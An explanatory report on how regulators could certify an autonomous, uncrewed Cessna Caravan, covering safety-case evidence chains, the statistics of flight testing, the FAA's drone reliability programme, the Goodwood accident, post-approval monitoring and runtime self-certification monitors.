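*On its approved routes, the aircraft causes a fatal accident less than once in ten million flight hours.*

The limit of one fatal accident in 10 million hours is only an illustration, since the authority would set it. A simple approach is to split it into ten equal shares, each allowing one fatal accident in 100 million hours. Eight shares go to the pilot's duties and one to mechanical failures that no pilot could have done anything about. The last is a reserve for causes that nobody has thought of, because the list of duties is probably incomplete.

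| Duty | Main evidence | What that evidence assumes | Evidence for the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the flight and revise the plan | Scenarios with real forecasts and notices | The aircraft receives current data | Audit of the operator's data supply |
| Control the aircraft | Simulation | The simulated aircraft handles like the real one | Flight tests |
| Keep clear of other aircraft | Proof and simulated encounters | The sensors detect aircraft early enough | Flights towards real aircraft |
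| Follow clearances | Proof | The software has understood the clearance | Trials with working controllers |
| Choose between conflicting instructions | Proof that the software applies its ranking | The ranking is right | Simulator sessions with pilots and controllers |
| Manage malfunctions | Deliberately introduced faults | The remote pilot takes over in time when needed | Human-factors trials with the operator's staff |
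| Notice that something is wrong | Tests with faults unknown to the developers | Every serious fault affects some sensor | Service record of crewed Caravans |
| Depart from a rule when safety requires it | Scenarios judged by experienced pilots | The scenarios resemble real emergencies | Accident and incident reports |

The Caravan has an advantage over a new design because crewed Caravans have flown more than 20 million hours. An event that happens once in 100,000 hours has therefore happened about 200 times. The manufacturer can use this record to estimate how often the software will have to handle a failed engine or an iced wing, but not how well it will handle them.

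### Keeping clear of other aircraft

The evidence for this duty might form a chain:

1. A proof shows that the program orders an avoiding manoeuvre within two seconds of registering a threat. It assumes that the program registers the threat in time.
2. Simulated encounters give a risk ratio of 0.1, meaning that the system prevents nine near collisions in ten. They assume a certain detection range and rate of turn.
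3. Flight tests measure both. They assume that the weather and the other aircraft were typical of the route.
4. Operating limits keep the Caravan out of weather that the tests didn't cover, and a traffic survey shows which aircraft use the route.

In an example of the third step, Reliable Robotics has completed flights under an FAA contract to validate a detect and avoid system for large unmanned aircraft around airports, according to *Aerospace Testing International*. The system is based on ACAS X, so the flights can supply measurements to compare with the many simulations of the ACAS X family.

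The duty's share of the top claim is one fatal collision in 100 million hours. If one near collision in ten is an actual collision, and every collision is fatal, the sum is:

near collisions per hour without the system × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 100 million.

Air traffic control and the choice of route must limit near collisions to one per million hours before the detect and avoid system acts. If the true rate is one per 100,000 hours, collisions alone will use up the whole allowance of one accident in ten million hours, even if the system performs exactly as specified.

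### The limits of flight testing

As in the SORA example, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once in a given number of hours takes about three times that many hours without a failure. This soon becomes impractical as the claimed failure rate falls.

| Claim: less than one failure in | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 aircraft flying 8 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 days |
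| 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 1 year |
| 1 million hours | 3 million | 10 years |
| 100 million hours | 300 million | 1,000 years |
| 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

A single failure raises the multiple from 3 to about 4.7. The manufacturer could fly the extra hours if it leaves the design unchanged. If it fixes the fault, the earlier hours were flown with a slightly different design, and someone has to argue that they still count.

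Starting again from zero gives an aircraft another chance to pass by luck, even though it seems stricter. An aircraft whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each attempt, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten. The certifier should therefore ask for the record of every attempt, including abandoned ones, and for what changed between them.

Flight testing can do much more if engineers cause rare events instead of waiting for them. Suppose a malfunction that would be fatal without the right response happens once in 10,000 hours. The software handles it correctly in 300 trials out of 300, so it probably fails less than once in 100. In another 300 trials, where the software has deliberately been made to fail, the remote pilot always recovers the aircraft. The combined rate is

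1/10,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 100 million hours.

The manufacturer has used 600 trials and a service record to support a claim that would otherwise take 300 million hours of flying. But the multiplication again assumes that failures are independent. If one electrical fault both disrupts the software and blanks the pilot's screen, the failure rate is one in a million hours, ten times the limit for the entire aircraft. A smaller problem is that if each of the three figures is 95% certain, the chance that all three hold may be only 85%.

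Simulation can help choose which trials to fly. Patchett and colleagues describe "virtual certification", in which engineers first run the decision-making software through a very large number of situations with a simple model of the aircraft. They then use detailed models to refine the boundary between safe and unsafe operation. Patchett and colleagues doubt that any authority will ever certify an aircraft on virtual evidence, but test pilots would use the results to concentrate on the uncertain cases.

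### The FAA's durability and reliability programme

The FAA relies far more heavily on flight testing for small drones. Its *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) for Amazon's MK27-2, an 89 lb (40 kg) delivery drone, require durability and reliability tests of the whole aircraft. Commenters asked for a structured software process, compliance with DO-178C, and the failure analysis that larger aircraft need. The FAA required none of these because it judged that the aircraft is low-risk and that successful testing would give enough confidence in its parts.

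The pass criteria are much the same as those for the Matternet M2. An industry group wanted to exempt precautionary landings in a safe place, but the FAA counts them as failures if they occur outside the designated recovery zone.

The FAA agrees a test programme with each applicant according to the intended operation, so the criteria set no single number of hours for every drone. Farm work in the countryside requires fewer hours than parcel delivery in a city. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability Flight Demonstration Program* (2020) calls for at least three aircraft in the same fixed configuration. If three drones each flew six hours a day for 100 days, they would accumulate 1,800 hours, enough to show less than one failure in 600 hours. At that pace, showing less than one failure in a million hours would take more than 450 years.

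A failure every 600 hours can be tolerable for a drone if few failures hurt anyone. The FAA limits this route to aircraft with a kinetic energy of at most 25,000 foot-pounds. The MK27-2 has about 14,000 at its top cruising speed. The Caravan has nearly 12 million, so it could not use the programme even if it stayed below the 400 ft ceiling.

The programme also includes deliberate failures. ASTM lists the loss of a motor, the radio link, satellite navigation and power at the control station. Where one pilot flies several drones, at least three must fail at the same time, with at least one needing the pilot's attention. However, many conditions require a minimum of only one or three demonstrations. Three successes out of three are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 37%.

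Emergency equipment can go untested. When EASA asked whether the programme would cover systems that a successful flight never uses, the FAA answered that the programme only has to show that these systems don't interfere with normal flight. ASTM's practice, however, calls for a test deployment of the parachute if the drone can't fly after losing a motor. If a safety case depends on a parachute, the certifier should check that this test was done.

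Even this simpler route takes years. ASSURE's *Establish Risk-Based Thresholds for Approvals Needed to Certify UAS for Safe Operation* (2022), an FAA-sponsored university study, followed several applicants for 23 months. The first estimate for the whole process was 90 days, but after two and a half years only a few companies had reached the main flight tests. Some gave up because of the delays and the time and resources full certification required. The FAA also changed the basis for the required hours partway through, which made it harder for applicants to draft budgets and test plans.

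The FAA stopped tying the hours to population density because density can misrepresent how many people a drone flies over. A drone may cross a city along an empty greenway, or fly over an industrial estate where nobody lives but thousands of people work. A safety case for the Caravan should likewise count the people under the route at the times when it flies.

### Finding the gaps in a safety case

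A proof may depend on a sensor that nobody has tested. The reviewer can check this by listing each condition the software must register as true for the formula to apply, such as "an aircraft is approaching". For each condition, there should be a test report showing how often what the software registers matches the facts. If the only support is the sensor manufacturer's brochure, the proof provides little assurance about the aircraft.

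A duty that belongs to nobody is hard to spot because each document may look complete. The software specification might leave icing to the remote pilot, while the procedures in the pilot's manual depend on an aircraft warning that no sensor can trigger. For each duty, the reviewer should ask which person or program is responsible, what information they will have, and how long they will have to act.

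Such a gap is likely at the boundary between two approvals. Since 2021, the FAA's type certification of low-risk drones has covered only the aircraft. The FAA approves minimum specifications for the control station and radio link, which it calls "associated elements", and considers the complete system when it approves the operation. Commenters on the Amazon criteria had asked for control stations designed to counter the effects of long periods with little to do. The reviewer of the aircraft can reasonably leave that problem to the reviewer of the operation, who may assume it has already been dealt with.

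Simulations can agree with each other and still be wrong. If engineers develop an avoidance program on one set of simulated encounters and then test it on more encounters from the same generator, any mistake in the generator affects both the program and the test. A detailed simulator is a useful check on a simple model, as it was for the Liverpool group's 500 ft test, but both may use the same wrong data about the aircraft. A better check is for the engineers to record the simulator's predictions and expected error before a flight test, then compare them with the results.

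The approved operation may also cover more conditions than the tests did. An operator might test the Caravan over flat farmland in summer and then ask to fly it through mountains in winter. The reviewer can compare the tested and permitted ranges for wind, temperature, visibility, terrain, traffic and number of aircraft per pilot. Wherever the permitted range is wider, the case needs either another argument or a tighter limit. The FAA does something similar for drones by writing the limits of the tests into the type certificate and flight manual.

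### The Goodwood accident

On 4 July 2019, the Alauda Airspeeder Mk II, a 95 kg unmanned scale model of a planned racing aircraft, went out of control during a demonstration at Goodwood in southern England. The remote pilot operated the kill switch, which should have cut the power, but it had no effect. The aircraft climbed to about 8,000 ft, into controlled airspace near a holding point for Gatwick Airport, until its battery ran out. It fell into a field about 40 m from occupied houses, and nobody was hurt.

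Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch found that the aircraft had not been designed, built or tested to any recognisable standard. The Civil Aviation Authority had reviewed the operator's safety case, asked for changes and granted an exemption to allow the flight. It had not met the operator or inspected the aircraft, and several statements in the safety case were untrue.

The safety case could have been perfectly logical and still failed, because the reviewers checked the operator's documents only against each other. An inspection would probably have revealed the poor workmanship. The kill switch also needed its own witnessed test at realistic range, because it was the last protection for people outside the display area. A certifier for the Caravan doesn't have time to repeat every test, but can pick the few items on which most of the case depends and watch those tests in person.

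### Monitoring and reporting after approval

A fleet of 50 Caravans, each flying 2,000 hours a year, accumulates 100,000 hours annually. A year without a fatal accident shows only that the fatal accident rate is probably below one in 33,000 hours. The operator would need 30 such years to show that the rate is probably below one in a million hours, so waiting for accidents is a poor way to check the safety case.

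The assumptions behind a safety case can be checked much sooner than its overall conclusion. Suppose the case assumes that the radio link fails on one flight in 1,000. A fleet of 50 aircraft, each making two flights a day, should then lose the link about 36 times a year. If it happens 60 times, the assumption is almost certainly wrong, and the operator can find this out without anyone being harmed. The operator can also measure the radar's detection range on every flight by recording how far away each aircraft that broadcasts its position is when the radar first detects it.

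Interventions by the remote pilot also deserve attention, because an operator that counts only accidents would record flights that needed one as successes. After each intervention, engineers can replay the situation in a simulator to see what the software would have done without it.

United States law already requires the holder of a type certificate to report certain failures within 24 hours of identifying them, and EU rules generally allow 72 hours for reportable occurrences. But the American list consists of events such as fires, engine failures and the loss of hydraulic power. It might not cover a case in which software chose a bad landing site while every part worked normally. The authority should therefore make reporting such decisions a condition of approval.

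Maintenance needs a similar adjustment. *FAA Final Rule Opens New Inspection Options for Single-Engine Turbines* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that from 11 January 2027 owners of single-engine turbine aeroplanes and of drones may use the manufacturer's inspection programmes or develop their own. The proposed rule (FAA, 2024) would have required the FAA to approve any programme that an owner wrote. An unmanned Caravan's programme should check for signs that a pilot would have noticed in flight, such as a new vibration or the smell of fuel.

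### Approving software updates

The FAA applies its ordinary rules on design changes to drones. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on matters such as weight, strength, reliability or operational characteristics, and major otherwise. Even a small edit, such as changing one number in the ranking of landing sites, should count as major if it could send the Caravan to a road instead of a field.

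Updates also weaken the service record. If the manufacturer changes the decision-making software every three months, the fleet flies only 25,000 hours on each version. Without an argument that earlier hours still apply, a failure-free record supports only a claim of less than one failure in about 8,000 hours, however long the aircraft has been in service. EASA warned the FAA that a test programme with many flight hours would discourage design changes. The FAA said in 2022 that it was still developing procedures for changing drones certified through such a programme.

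Costello and Adams cite a principle from the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons that developers should run regression tests after a change to confirm that safety-critical systems still work. For the Caravan, this would mean repeating the proofs, the scenarios and the simulated encounters, including every situation in which a remote pilot has had to intervene. The manufacturer can use the safety case to identify what else to repeat. If an update makes the aircraft turn more gently to save fuel, the simulations no longer support the risk ratio, because they assumed a faster turn.

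### Aircraft that check their own compliance

*Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) proposed that an aircraft should keep checking whether it is still within the limits of its certification. Under this "self-certification", an aircraft that left those limits would only detect the problem and try to stop it from getting worse. It is not expected to re-certify itself.

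The decision-making program would use a "self model", which describes the aircraft's parts and what they can currently do, and a "safety model", which contains the limits and assumptions from the safety case. Runtime monitors compare the two. In one example, an unmanned aircraft must send its status to the ground at least once a second:

□ ◇≤1 send(flightStatus, user)

The self model defines a working antenna as one that can both send and receive. When the antenna is damaged, the monitor infers that the aircraft can't send and reports a violation. The program then looks for a remedy, such as another way to communicate, and makes an emergency landing if there is none.

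The monitor's conclusion doesn't follow from the definition, because a damaged antenna has lost at least one of its two abilities but may still be able to send. In Fisher and colleagues' example, the program accounts for this possibility afterwards, so the error causes only a false alarm. If an aircraft landed as soon as the monitor reported a violation, the same error could cause an unnecessary forced landing.

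Engineers would at first write the monitors by hand, because safety cases are long, informal documents. Some of the Caravan's assumptions would be easy to convert into monitors, such as the detection range, the rate of turn and the age of the weather data. A sensor that should report 20 times a second but reports only 10 is also easy to catch. A sensor that reports on time but gives the wrong position is harder to catch. No monitor can establish that the ranking of instructions is right or that the list of duties is complete.

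The aircraft also needs a safe response when it detects that it has left its certified limits. If the Caravan's radar loses half its range over a town, landing at once may endanger more people than flying on to an airport despite the fault. The manufacturer has to include that choice in the original safety case, with its own evidence, because the rest of the case doesn't cover the conditions in which the aircraft will make it.
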